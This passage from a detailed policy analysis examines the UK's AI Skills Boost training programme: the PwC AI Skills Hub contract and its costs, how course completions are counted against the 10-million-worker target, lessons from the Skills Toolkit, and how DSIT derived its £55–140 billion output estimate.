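UKRI (2024) invited bids for the Hub contract on 16 July 2024, eleven months before Starmer announced AI Skills Boost, the programme the Hub now serves. It wanted a skills hub for the four industries as part of BridgeAI, an Innovate UK programme to spread AI in parts of the economy that use little of it. The date is awkward for the Conservatives, who called the website "embarrassing" and a waste of taxpayers' money. Officials must have done most of the planning while the party was in office, because it lost the general election only 12 days before the invitation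 appeared. Labour was in power when UKRI chose PwC that December.

In its award notice, UKRI (2025) valued the contract at £4,148,645 before VAT, which people have variously quoted as £4 million, £4.1 million and £4.2 million. With VAT, which goes back to the Treasury, the total is just under £5 million. Eleven bidders competed, and UKRI gave quality 85% of the marks and price 15%. PwC won with a price about £18,000 below the maximum of £4,166,667. Bidders had little reason to go much lower because price earned so few marks.

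A commentary in Computer Weekly criticised the choice of PwC and called for an investigation into why UKRI had preferred a large consultancy to established digital skills training providers that also bid. UKRI did not name the losing bidders or publish their scores in the notice, so outsiders cannot tell how close the contest was.

### What PwC had to do for the money

UKRI classified the contract as "business and management consultancy services" and not as web development. That fits the list of tasks in the specification, the part of the contract where UKRI set out what it wanted:

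- Build a website that lists AI courses, with a tool for firms to assess their training needs and a map of AI talent.
- Research gaps in skills and training, and publish the findings in regular white papers.
- Help 500 organisations in the four industries to train staff in the first six months, rising to 2,000 over the next year.
- Run workshops, webinars, roadshows and similar events across the UK.
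- Put firms in touch with AI developers, sellers of AI tools and potential recruits.
- Find a source of income that could keep the Hub running until March 2034.

Kalam was right that PwC had not written any of the courses, but UKRI had excluded "course content development" from the contract. UKRI kept ownership of whatever PwC created under the contract, so a later supplier could in principle reuse the research and the catalogue.

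Nobody has produced evidence that the Hub earns commission on the paid courses it lists. The last task on the list may still raise suspicion, because a directory that must eventually support itself could charge providers for listings or take a share of their fees. Computer Weekly described the Hub as a "bookmark or affiliate list", and affiliate lists normally earn commission on sales.

### Did £4.1 million buy a list of links?

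Several critics have made this charge. Kalam called the Hub "a bookmarks site", and Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* said that for £4.1 million the public got "a list of 14 links to courses that already existed". The catalogue had hundreds of links. The description is otherwise fair for the website but not for the contract, which also paid for events, research and work with employers.

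PwC did at least some of that work. It held events around the country, and says it had consulted over 2,000 "employers and learners" by late January 2026 through interviews, surveys and focus groups. This does not show whether it met the target in UKRI's specification, which was for 2,000 organisations to receive help with training. PwC's count includes individual learners, and those it consulted may not have received help.

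Nobody outside UKRI and PwC can tell how much of the money went on the website. UKRI blacked out PwC's prices and nearly all of its bid before publishing the contract, citing commercial confidentiality. Tech Policy Press was only partly right to complain that the exact cost was not public, because the total had been public for a year. The split between website, events and research, which would settle the argument, remains secret.

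Two other projects give a rough idea of what the government pays for a site like this. Patel recalled that the Department for Education spent more than £1 million in 2020 on the "skills toolkit", an online list of free digital and numeracy courses. The government has budgeted up to £1.5 million over two and a half years to replace the Hub, including choosing and checking the courses. If PwC's website cost something similar, as much as £3 million was left for the other work. Critics' estimates were far lower. Kalam thought a small British firm could have built a better site for less than 5% of the price, or about £200,000, and Content Design London, which sells this kind of work, thought it should have cost "thousands".

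The better criticism of the contract is that it had achieved little by the relaunch. About 2,000 people had registered by then, or about £2,000 of the contract per person. Registrations had risen to 65,965 by 24 April, according to the written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, which brought the figure down to about £63 per person, but much of the increase probably came from the publicity around Kendall's announcement. Registrations are also a poor measure of the events and research, which were meant to help firms whether or not their staff opened an account.

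Baroness Lloyd wrote on 13 April that the government will assess value for money, using measures such as training uptake, time saved and firms' use of AI. The contract's original term had already ended on 31 March 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's public register of contracts. UKRI had an option to extend the contract by up to a year for £822,522. It probably did so, since the Hub stayed online, though no notice of an extension seems to have appeared. A full extension would bring the total to £4.97 million before VAT.

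### What personal data learners hand over

An account is free, but registering requires personal information. UKRI's specification required PwC to collect at least each person's name, email address and job title, and their employer's name, postcode, size and industry. PwC also had to collect data for monitoring equality and diversity, and to ask how far the employer already used AI, on a five-step scale from being interested in it to having it as part of "the business DNA". Six to 12 months later, PwC was to ask learners whether they were using their new skills and whether they had trained anyone else. It was to remove names before reporting the results to UKRI.

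These questions make sense for a programme that helps companies, and UKRI needed some of the answers to judge whether the Hub was reaching small firms and every region. They are less relevant to a retired person or a jobseeker who wants a 20-minute course. PwC may have shortened the form since UKRI wrote the specification in 2024, although the form still included the question about industry after the relaunch.

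In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked where the government held this data and which companies would have access to it. Baroness Lloyd named three organisations in her answer of 27 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. UKRI is the data controller, which decides how and why the Hub uses the data and is legally responsible for it. PwC is the data processor, which handles the data on UKRI's instructions. Invision Community provides the platform and stores the data in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where British law allows UK organisations to send personal data. Invision is an American company, however, so the location of its servers does not settle the questions that the programme's critics have raised about foreign control.

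The answer is less informative about sharing. Baroness Lloyd wrote that data is "only shared where legally permitted", for example with service providers such as Invision or where the law requires it, but every organisation has to obey that rule anyway. A list of named people at firms that are interested in AI but have not yet bought any would be valuable to companies selling AI software, and the answer does not rule out sharing it with them if learners consent. There is no evidence that this has happened. The contract's schedule on handling personal data might have clarified the rules, but UKRI blacked out its details too.

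Baroness Lloyd's answer also covers only the Hub. Learners who click through to a course go to the provider's website, where the provider's privacy terms apply and they may need to open another account. For most people, the provider probably has a more revealing record than the Hub does, because it can see which lessons they took, how long they spent on them and what they got wrong.

### The replacement website

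The government started looking for a new site about four months after the relaunch. In June, DSIT's *Request for Information* (2026) asked suppliers about an "accessible, scalable" platform with reliable course content. DSIT's *Invitation to Tender* (2026) followed on 10 August. It was issued in the department's name, although Burnham had abolished the department in July. It invited bids for a single website to replace AI Skills Boost and AI Skills Hub, with a budget of up to £1.5 million before VAT. The contract would run from October 2026 to 31 March 2029, with an option for the government to end it every 12 months and an option to extend it by up to a year.

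DSIT did not mention the criticism of the Hub in the tender, but many of its requirements match the complaints.

| Complaint about the Hub | What DSIT asked for |
|---|---|
| Two services with confusing names | One integrated platform |
| Poor accessibility | Accessibility and testing |
| Confusing navigation | Research before the design stage, and a "user-focused" site |
| Dead, missing or very old courses | Regular content reviews and continuous upkeep of the catalogue |
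| A course based on US law | Quality checks on courses |
| A course listed without its provider's knowledge | Quality checks on providers, and a way for them to submit courses |
| A gap-analysis page closed to visitors | Diagnostic and self-assessment tools |
| Fees for most courses | Not mentioned |
| No browsing without an account | User accounts, with no mention of open browsing |

The requirements for the catalogue are the biggest improvement. UKRI had asked PwC to "research, curate and organise" courses, which allowed a long list that nobody had examined closely. DSIT wants the new supplier to check courses and providers, and to keep checking them. A supplier that did this properly would probably have noticed that a module on copyright described American law. It would probably also end up with a shorter catalogue, since £1.5 million over 30 months is £50,000 a month, which has to cover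 building, hosting and support as well as the checks.

The main gap is in the rules on fees. The published summary of the tender does not require the supplier to display prices, put free courses first or leave out paid ones. DSIT did ask for "metadata management", meaning upkeep of the labels attached to each course, and price could be one of those labels. But a learner could still be offered a £750 course on a well-designed, accessible website that promises free training.

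The contract was due to start in October, but the government does not appear to have awarded it by early December 2026. If UKRI extended PwC's contract for the full year, the current Hub can stay online until 31 March 2027.

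## How a trained worker is counted

The target is 10 million workers, but the government measures progress in completed courses. The two numbers would match only if every learner were a worker and completed exactly one course. Someone who finishes an introduction to chatbots, a lesson on writing prompts and a course on spreadsheets adds three to the total. The government has not published a count of the people trained, or a rule for what a worker must do to count towards the 10 million.

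### The first million courses

The million courses announced in January numbered exactly 1,001,147. According to DSIT's explainer, the figure covers AI courses at every level, from beginners' lessons to advanced training in data science and machine learning engineering. Each completed course counted once, whether it was a 20-minute introduction or an advanced course. The learners included the founding partners' staff, customers and online platform users. DSIT also counted courses from the 2025 round of One Big Thing, an annual training drive for civil servants.

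DSIT will not break the total down by partner or by course, citing "commercial sensitivity", so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The civil service has more than half a million staff. If each of them had taken one course, One Big Thing would account for more than half of the first million. The real share is probably smaller, and civil servants do belong in a count of workers. But a million courses taken largely by civil servants and technology company staff would be a very different achievement from a million taken by people in small firms. The target includes at least 2 million workers in such firms, and the government has published no figure for them.

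The first million courses also came before Skills England's benchmark, so nobody who took them could have earned the badge at the time. Some may have taken a course that the agency later approved.

Ministers have described the figure more loosely than DSIT did. In April, Narayan told Parliament that the programme had delivered more than a million "free AI training courses to workers across the UK", in the answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. DSIT's explainer does not say that every course was free or that every learner had a job, so a "platform user" could be a student or a pensioner. It also does not explain how the companies checked that learners were in the UK.

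### People, new skills and extra training

The completion figure sets an upper limit on the number of people trained. The first million courses reached a million people if everyone took one course, but half a million if the average was two. The partners could probably give a more precise number, since most online training platforms require an account, but DSIT has not published how many accounts there are.

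The total also does not measure whether anyone learned something new. An engineer who clicks through a compulsory company course on familiar material counts the same as a beginner who learns to write a first prompt.

The hardest thing to establish is how much of this training happened because of the programme. The eleven partners sell AI tools, use them, or both, and they had good reasons to train customers and staff before they signed up. Some of their own schemes are very large. In June 2026, the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* credited Accenture's Regenerative AI initiative with reaching more than one million people across the UK. That number is not comparable with course completions, because "reaching" is a vague word and the initiative also helps people get online, but it gives an idea of how much training a single partner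 can report from its own scheme.

DSIT could make a rough estimate of the programme's effect by asking the same companies how many AI courses they delivered in the seven months before June 2025, although some of the increase since then would be due to the spread of AI tools. The government could fairly defend its target by replying that it covers all workers trained, including those who would have learned anyway. But that defence doesn't justify ministers' repeated claim that the programme "delivered" all of these courses.

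### Registered learners on the Hub

The government publishes one number that is closer to a count of people, the number of registered learners on the AI Skills Hub. The January figure comes from PwC and the other two from ministers' written answers. The daily rates are calculated from the totals.

| Date in 2026 | Registered learners | New registrations per day since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
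| Late January | just over 2,000 | – |
| 19 March | 55,952 | about 1,080 |
| 24 April | 65,965 | about 280 |

The Hub, the website that the government presents as the way into its training, is reaching only a small part of the workforce. Registrations jumped after Kendall's announcement and then slowed to about a quarter of that pace. If the Hub kept adding 280 people a day, it would have roughly 540,000 registered learners at the end of 2030, about one-twentieth of the target. The planned replacement site or more publicity could change this, and workers can count towards the target without using the Hub.

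A registered learner has opened an account and may not have finished, or even started, a course. The government has not published how many have finished one, and it may not know. Learners take the courses on the providers' own websites, so the Hub would need the providers to report completions.

In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how many users had registered and completed a course through the Hub. Baroness Lloyd's reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave the number of registrations on the Hub and cited the programme's million courses, but did not say how many courses had been completed through the Hub. In April, an MP asked how many people had taken courses through it. Narayan replied eight days later that it had "not proved possible" to answer before Prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session, according to Parallel Parliament.

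The department was asked again on 21 May, this time also about how it tracked people and courses. Its answer of 5 June described no method. It also called the Hub the "host" of the programme behind the first million courses, which could mislead a quick reader, since almost none of those courses can have been taken through the site.

Three days later, in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, Kendall (2026) announced a new total of 1.7 million courses delivered as of April. This was probably the "progress update" promised in the answer of 5 June, but it again included no count of people and no breakdown. The government does not appear to have published a later figure by December 2026.

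The partners added about 700,000 completions between January and April, while the Hub added about 64,000 registered learners. Each new registrant would have had to finish about 11 courses to account for the increase, so most of it must have come from elsewhere. It is not clear whether the new total of 1.7 million includes courses from the organisations that joined in January. If it does, part of the increase came from counting more organisations.

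### Is the programme on course for 10 million?

The answer depends mostly on how many courses each person takes, and nobody has published that figure. The first million courses took about seven months, or roughly 143,000 a month. At that rate, the total would be 7.9 million courses at the start of 2030 and 9.6 million at the end, and "by 2030" could mean either date. The next 700,000 courses took about three months, or around 233,000 a month. This table shows both rates as numbers of people.

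| Courses per person | Early rate, start of 2030 | Early rate, end of 2030 | Faster rate, start of 2030 | Faster rate, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.9 million | 9.6 million | 12.2 million | 15.0 million |
| Two | 3.9 million | 4.8 million | 6.1 million | 7.5 million |
| Three | 2.6 million | 3.2 million | 4.1 million | 5.0 million |

At the early rate, the programme would miss the target even if nobody took a second course. At the faster rate, it would comfortably meet the target if each person took one course, but would fall well short if each took two. To train 10 million people in two courses each by the end of 2030, the partners would have to deliver about 320,000 courses a month from April 2026.

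The faster rate is also uncertain, because the government did not give the exact dates in January and April when its counts ended. If the dates were nearly four months apart, the rate was closer to 175,000 a month, and the total would be about 9.4 million courses at the start of 2030 and 11.5 million at the end of that year.

Any straight-line projection is likely to be wrong. The first learners were probably the easiest to reach, since many worked for the partners or already used their products. But the NHS, which employs well over a million people, has also joined the programme. If it required all of them to take a 20-minute course, the total would jump within months. The government could plausibly announce 10 million course completions before the end of 2030, but it is much more doubtful that it will have trained 10 million workers by then, and the present figures could not show whether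 it had.

### The Skills Toolkit

The Department for Education has had serious trouble with a similar count before. In April 2020, early in the first Covid-19 lockdown, it launched the Skills Toolkit, a list of free online courses from companies and charities. That October, Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, said the courses were having a "transformational impact" on people on furlough, the scheme that paid the wages of workers whose jobs had stopped.

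Billy Camden, a reporter at FE Week, found in *‘Deeply concerning’: Minister’s ‘Skills Toolkit’ figures prove inaccurate, DfE admits* that 39 of the Skills Toolkit's 79 courses could be used without registering. Three providers of such courses told Camden that they counted visits to web addresses instead, and the department reported those visits as people starting courses. The department had already backed away from its claim that 136,000 people started courses in the first month. Parallel Parliament's *Skills Toolkit* (2021) gives the department's later estimate of only 138,000 registrations after eight months.

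Parliament received some of the faulty figures. When the shadow chancellor, Anneliese Dodds, asked about take-up, the skills minister, Gillian Keegan, reported 97,615 course starts up to 30 September 2020. Two weeks later she gave a figure of 118,011 up to 4 October, which would mean more than 20,000 new starts in four days. The department could not confirm this increase. As with the AI Skills Hub, Parliament asked about people but was given numbers of courses. An answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament also included the Toolkit's 1.1 million page views.

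Completions sound more reliable than registrations, but each provider had its own definition. Camden, in *Revealed*, collected several of them.

| Provider | What counted as a completion |
|---|---|
| Corndel, a training company | Spending at least three minutes on one part of the course |
| Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity | Clicking "next course" or "back to course start page" at the end of a resource |
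| Learning Curve Group, a training company | Submitting assessments and scoring 75% |
| FutureLearn, an online course platform | Marking more than 90% of the steps as done, trying every test question and scoring over 70% |

The department added all of these together, so a three-minute visit to a page of videos counted the same as a pass in a marked assessment. Even the three-minute rule excluded nearly everyone who opened Corndel's course, which had 9,975 registrations and 178 completions.

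The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees how government uses official figures, wrote to the department's chief statistician in March 2021. In the letter, *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions*, deputy director Mary Gregory welcomed the department's decision to publish Toolkit data alongside its apprenticeship statistics. But Gregory objected that the department had twice used unpublished figures in answers to Parliament, and that its notes left out some limitations, such as which countries the data covered.

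Camden's *DfE knuckles rapped by stats watchdog over Skills Toolkit data* reported the department's reply that it had known from the start that providers counted differently, and had labelled the figures "experimental" for that reason. That is a reasonable way to publish imperfect data, but ministers left the label out when they celebrated the numbers. Later that month, officials added a warning that a completion "may simply represent that a user has accessed learning material" and disclosed that they did not know which country learners were in, according to Camden's *DfE admits official Skills Toolkit completion data may just be starts*.

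The last totals, for May 2022, were about 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions. According to Camden, in *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review*, the department then stopped publishing them because some providers were not sending complete data. It later closed the Toolkit.

There is no evidence that any AI Skills Boost partner counts a three-minute visit as a completed course. But DSIT relies on the same arrangement, in which companies count their own learners and report a total, and it has not published the definitions they use. Pember, who ran further education funding in government before joining HOLEX, told Patel that the lesson of the Toolkit was that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration numbers". The programme's main figure is at least for completions, which is an improvement if the partners define completion well.

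The government was more open about course figures for the Toolkit than it is for AI Skills Boost. By early 2021 it had published registrations and completions for individual courses from 12 providers. One of the most popular courses was in Python programming, from Cisco, which is now a partner in AI Skills Boost. This weakens the argument that course figures are too commercially sensitive to release. Barclays or BT may have better reasons to keep details of their staff training private, but DSIT could publish separate totals for employees and the public without naming any company.

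### The comparison with the Open University

In January, the UK government compared the programme with the Open University by number of people, setting the university's roughly 2 million graduates against a target of 10 million workers. By June, Kendall had widened the claim from "the biggest targeted training programme" to "the biggest national training effort".

The partners had delivered 1.7 million courses by April 2026. Even if every course went to a different person, the programme had not yet taught more people than the Open University.

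The comparison makes little sense because the amounts of study are so different. A British honours degree takes about 3,600 hours, as it has 360 credits and each usually stands for ten hours of work. Two million degrees would therefore take about 7.2 billion hours. If 10 million workers each took the longest foundation course, which lasts nine hours, they would study for 90 million hours in total, one-eightieth as much. If they each took a 20-minute course, the total would be about 3.3 million hours, less than a two-thousandth of the time for the degrees.

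The government may have meant "targeted training" to exclude ordinary education, but the Open University is itself ordinary education, and the government has not published a list of the programmes it compared. A member of the House of Lords made a better comparison in November 2025, two months before the announcement. According to Westminster Brief, the member suggested the Open University as a model for AI courses because it taught at a distance and, with the help of BBC broadcasts, reached people who could not or would not attend in person. AI Skills Boost shares that aim and reaches people in a similar way, but it teaches them less.

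### The government's plans for evaluation

DSIT has promised to monitor the programme so that it can measure the economic returns more accurately. Baroness Lloyd described this monitoring most fully in her April answer on the Hub's value for money. The government will track training uptake, time saved, cost savings, firms' use of AI and how people use the platform. Its surveys will cover learners' skills, employability and access to AI resources.

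These are sensible things to measure, and they go well beyond counting completions. But survey results depend on who replies and how well people judge their own progress. Someone who enjoyed a course is more likely to answer, and may feel more skilled without working any differently. Measuring time saved is harder still, because an employer needs to know how long the task took before the training. Baroness Lloyd did not mention a comparison group of similar workers who took no course, or a date for the results.

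It is also unclear how far these plans cover the programme outside the Hub, since Narayan promised only to track delivery of AI Skills Boost. Enterprise Nation reported in June that partners would join working groups on badging and evaluation, so the methods were probably still under discussion a year after the programme began. The partners know their own data best, but they also benefit from good results, which is a reason to have someone independent check the figures.

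It would be unreasonable to expect the UK government to track every learner into their next job. Singapore, which subsidises a lot of adult training, doesn't do that either. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) reported that 44% of the 8,000 people who completed its career transition programmes in information and communications technology between June 2022 and March 2025 found new roles or employment within six months. The ministry generally doesn't track job placements after shorter courses, because these are meant to help people do their current jobs better.

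### What a sound count would need

Counting people is a much more modest request, and England already does it for other adult courses. The Department for Education's *Further education and skills* recorded 365,530 adults taking essential skills courses between August 2025 and April 2026, down 14.8% from the same period a year earlier. The department also had breakdowns of the figures, so it could attribute much of the fall to fewer apprentices taking English and maths courses. DSIT now publishes a single total for AI Skills Boost, and could not use it to explain a similar change to the public.

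Colleges and training providers send the government a record for each learner. The AI partners would probably not agree to do the same, because they would have to share personal data about customers and staff, and a 20-minute course hardly justifies the paperwork. Each company could instead count each of its learners once and report only the total. DSIT would still count someone twice if they took courses from both Google and IBM, but a survey asking a few thousand learners which other providers they had used would be enough to estimate that overlap.

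DSIT would also have to decide what "trained" means. The simplest rule would be to count each UK worker who holds the AI foundations badge once, since the badge at least requires a course that covers all six skills. This rule would exclude advanced courses, which the department could report separately. It would also reset the count to almost zero, because the first million completions came before the badge. That may be why the government has not adopted it. The government does not appear to have published the number of badges awarded so far.

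Whichever rule the government chose, the partners would need a shared definition of completion, ideally with a short test at the end. They would also have to ask learners whether they work, where they live and how large their employer is, which would take three optional questions at the end of a course. Without the answers, the government would not know whether it had reached its target of 2 million workers in small and medium-sized firms.

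## Where the £140 billion figure comes from

DSIT estimated that businesses across the economy could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to UK output in 2030 by using AI. The government used the higher figure when it announced free training for every adult. The calculation does not include the training programme, AI Skills Boost, or the number of workers it trains.

Output here means gross value added (GVA), the value of what an economy produces minus the inputs used up, which is close to gross domestic product. The gain is for one year, 2030, compared with what the economy would otherwise produce. The UK government's January press release, *Free AI training for all*, said that "increasing the adoption of AI" could unlock up to £140 billion a year. It did not credit the courses with this gain, and it left out the lower end of the range, £55 billion. DSIT's explainer, published the same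 day, gave both figures and called the estimate "highly uncertain".

### The calculation in five steps

DSIT started from a forecast by economists at the OECD, a research and policy organisation whose members are mostly rich countries. They expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of UK labour productivity, the amount each worker produces, over ten years. The forecast has a slow, a medium and a rapid scenario. DSIT wanted a sum of money for 2030, only six years into the decade, so it had to decide how much of the ten-year gain would have arrived by then. It published this worked example for the medium scenario:

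1. The share of firms using AI rises from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. If it grows by the same percentage every year, it reaches 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) = 19.2% in 2030.
2. That is 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8% of the level expected in 2034.
3. Extra productivity growth of 0.97 points a year adds up to 1.0097^10 − 1 = 10.1% over the decade.
4. The gain by 2030 is 40.8% of that, or 4.1%.
5. DSIT expects GVA of £2,840 billion in 2030 without the gain, and 4.1% of that is about £117 billion.

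The £2,840 billion is the UK's 2024 GVA of £2,568 billion plus growth of about 10.6%, which the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, predicted in March 2025.

DSIT did not publish the same working for the other two scenarios, but its inputs are enough to reproduce them.

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in 2024 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Firms using AI in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
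| Firms using AI in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| 2030 adoption as a share of 2034 adoption | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Extra productivity growth per year | 0.39 points | 0.97 points | 1.27 points |
| Productivity gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Productivity gain by 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

The slow and rapid cases match the two ends of DSIT's range, with the rapid one rounded down to £140 billion. So the government's headline figure corresponds to AI spreading as fast as the OECD thinks plausible, with twelve times as many firms using it in 2034 as in 2024.

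### How the OECD reached 0.4 to 1.3 points

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues multiplied three numbers for each sector: how much AI improves the tasks it can help with, the share of the sector's tasks it can help with, and the share of firms that use it.

They put the improvement at 30%, the average of the three most precisely measured effects from experiments. Experiments have found gains of around 14% in customer service and up to 56% in coding. For the second number, they used existing ratings of whether AI could make each task in an American database of occupations significantly faster. AI could speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, IT, publishing and professional services, and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

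For example, if AI can help with half the tasks in a sector and 60% of its firms use it, the sector would become 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9% more efficient. This method gives a relatively high estimate for the UK because the five sectors that AI affects most make up around 23% of its economy, close to the American share and well above the roughly 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan.

Filippucci and colleagues define the third number, adoption, more strictly than most surveys do. It is the share of firms that use AI systematically in their core business, which excludes firms where someone occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot. The UK had no survey comparable with those of most other G7 countries, so they estimated its starting rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The 5% in DSIT's first step is therefore a statistical prediction.

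They then assumed that AI would spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few firms were left to adopt it. They based the slow scenario on the history of electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the rapid one on mobile phones.

The scenarios also differ in what AI can do. The slow one assumes the language models of 2023 on their own. The other two assume the same models with additional software built around them, which lets them help with more tasks. This widens DSIT's range considerably. Between the slow and medium scenarios, adoption in 2034 rises by a little over half, but the productivity gain rises two and a half times. Much of the difference must come from better software, which staff training would not provide.

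All three scenarios now look dated on this point. The AI systems that firms can buy in late 2026 do much more than a 2023 model, with or without extra software, so the OECD's estimate of the share of tasks is probably too low. The gain could therefore be larger than £140 billion in the long run. The effect on the 2030 figure is smaller, because that figure depends heavily on how quickly firms change the way they work.

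### DSIT's additional assumptions

DSIT, not the OECD, estimated the gain for 2030. It started from the OECD paper's figure of 5% adoption in 2024, then assumed that adoption would grow by a constant percentage each year and that the gain would rise in proportion to adoption.

The OECD's model multiplies by adoption, so it is consistent with the model to assume that gains rise in proportion to adoption. The medium and rapid scenarios assume the same software, and their results are close to proportional. Adoption in 2034 is 28% higher in the rapid scenario than in the medium one, and the ten-year gain is 33% higher. Real firms may be slower, because a company can start using AI in its core business and take years to reorganise around it. The gain in 2030 would then lag behind adoption.

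DSIT also made a slip in applying the assumption. The OECD's extra growth starts from the economy of 2024, so the gain in 2024 itself should be zero. Any benefits that firms were already getting from AI that year were part of its GVA. But DSIT's formula gives 5 ÷ 60 of the ten-year gain in 2024 under the rapid scenario, or about £29 billion. Measuring the rise in adoption since 2024, instead of its level, removes the problem and lowers the top of the range to about £120 billion.

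The constant growth rate, by contrast, makes DSIT's estimate more cautious, whether or not DSIT intended that. It replaces the OECD's S-shaped curve with one that gets steeper every year until 2034, so more of the increase comes after 2030. An S-shaped curve that starts at 5%, reaches 60% in 2034 and eventually levels off at 100% would pass 28% in 2030, compared with DSIT's 22%. That would raise the top of the range to about £180 billion.

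The OECD's 5% starting adoption rate is a bigger weakness than either of DSIT's own assumptions because the result is so sensitive to it. If the true rate in 2024 was 10%, DSIT's method gives £187 billion for the rapid scenario. Oddly, this means that a country that had already adopted more AI has more to gain by 2030. This happens because DSIT keeps the ten-year total fixed, so a higher starting rate only brings the gain forward.

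| Extra GVA in 2030 | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's method | £55bn | £117bn | £141bn |
| No gain in 2024 | £44bn | £97bn | £120bn |
| S-shaped adoption | £59bn | £136bn | £180bn |
| No gain in 2024 and S-shaped adoption | £48bn | £118bn | £161bn |
| 10% of firms using AI in 2024 | £73bn | £155bn | £187bn |

Correcting both the 2024 gain and the shape of the curve barely changes the medium estimate. DSIT's arithmetic is therefore reasonable as a rough guide, and £140 billion isn't an extreme reading of the OECD's work. However, DSIT may have counted some of the benefit twice, which the table can't show. It added its gain to the OBR's forecast, which may already have included some benefit from AI.

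### What other economists find

The larger uncertainty is in the OECD's forecast. Its economists used a framework from the economist Daron Acemoglu, but they disagree with him about the size of the numbers that go into it. Acemoglu used the framework in 2024 to predict that AI would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States. By DSIT's method, 0.1 points would be worth roughly £11 billion to £14 billion to the UK in 2030.

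The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has since modelled the UK separately. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI will raise output by 3.3% after five years and 8% after ten. If the five years run from 2025 to 2030, 3.3% of DSIT's forecast GVA is about £93 billion, well inside the range. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the IMF model works differently, with firms adopting AI for a task only when that is cheaper than paying people to do it.

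In their estimate, Bellon and colleagues assume that the UK has already dealt with its planning delays, energy costs and shortage of finance for growing firms. Most of the gain they estimate comes from extra investment in computing and equipment. The improvement in efficiency alone is only 0.5% after five years, or about £15 billion. They add that the output figure may overstate the benefit to the UK where firms buy services from foreign suppliers.

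### How many firms use AI

The government said in January that only one in six UK businesses, or about 17%, was using AI "as of mid-2025". The rates of 24.3% for the smallest firms and 44.4% for the largest come from a footnote to the same press release. Both are well above 17%, which is hard to reconcile if the figures measure the same thing.

The figures come from different surveys. The one in six is from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 private businesses with at least five staff, carried out between February and early May 2025. It excluded education, health and public administration. The footnote cites the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and its numbers match a survey from late December 2025. Caithness Business' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), a repost of the ONS results, gives 25% for all businesses and 44% for large ones.

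| Survey | All firms covered | Smallest firms | Largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, February to May 2025 | 16% | 14% | 36% |
| ONS, late December 2025 | 25% | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| ONS, June 2026 | 35% (firms with ten or more staff) | 28% | 49% |

The time between the surveys explains part of the gap. The ONS rate for all businesses rose by 15 points between September 2023 and December 2025, and if it rose steadily, it would have been about 20% in spring 2025. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the questions, the sectors covered and the people who answered. DSIT's interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, who may not have known about colleagues using chatbots on their own.

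The government took its headline number from the older survey, which made adoption look lower than it did in the latest official statistics. It used the newer survey to show that the smallest firms were 45% less likely than large ones to use AI. DSIT's own survey would have given a wider gap of 61%. Officials should have told readers that the two claims came from different surveys, though there is no sign that they chose the numbers to mislead.

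Small firms lag behind large ones on any measure. Using the ONS data, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge found that AI adoption among large firms rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, but reached only 26% among firms with fewer than 50 staff.

Other surveys differ by much more. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives that put the share of UK firms using at least one AI technology at 71%. It explains that executives tend to report any use anywhere in the firm, which gives higher rates than asking about particular workers or functions. In the ONS's own surveys, 55% of employed and self-employed people said in mid-2026 that they used AI for work or education.

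None of these rates can be used directly in DSIT's formula, because the OECD's definition requires regular use in a firm's core business. The ONS began asking about depth of use in June 2026. Only 10% of the firms that used AI said they used it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all firms with ten or more staff. Under DSIT's formula, adoption in 2026 ranges from 7% in the slow scenario to 8% in the rapid one. The ONS headline rate of 35% is far above all three scenarios, while the rate of extensive use is below them. "Extensively" isn't quite the OECD's definition either, so two years into the forecast it is still impossible to tell which scenario the UK is following.

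Firms report similarly mixed results. In DSIT's survey, 56% of businesses using AI said their employees' overall productivity had risen, but 77% had seen no change in revenue. Both can be true if staff are saving time that firms have not yet turned into sales, but saving time is not enough on its own to raise GVA.

### DSIT's estimate for the training programme

DSIT did estimate what the training might be worth, and the answer was just over £7.5 billion a year. The sum is in the same explainer and is much simpler than the other one:

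10 million workers × £77,000 × 1% = £7.7 billion

The £77,000 is the average GVA per worker in 2024, and the 1% is the assumed increase in a worker's output after training. DSIT called the assumption cautious, citing IMF research in which UK workers with AI skills earned about 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation. Whether a short course has any such effect and whether the programme will reach 10 million people are separate questions.

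Halving either the gain or the number of workers would halve the result, to about £3.9 billion. DSIT also assumed that the people who take the courses produce as much as the average worker. The total would be lower if many of them worked part-time or in low-paid jobs.

The £140 billion is about 18 times as large. To produce that much, the training would have to raise each of the 10 million workers' output by £14,000 a year, which is 18% of average output per worker. DSIT never claimed it would, and nobody involved in the programme appears to believe it.

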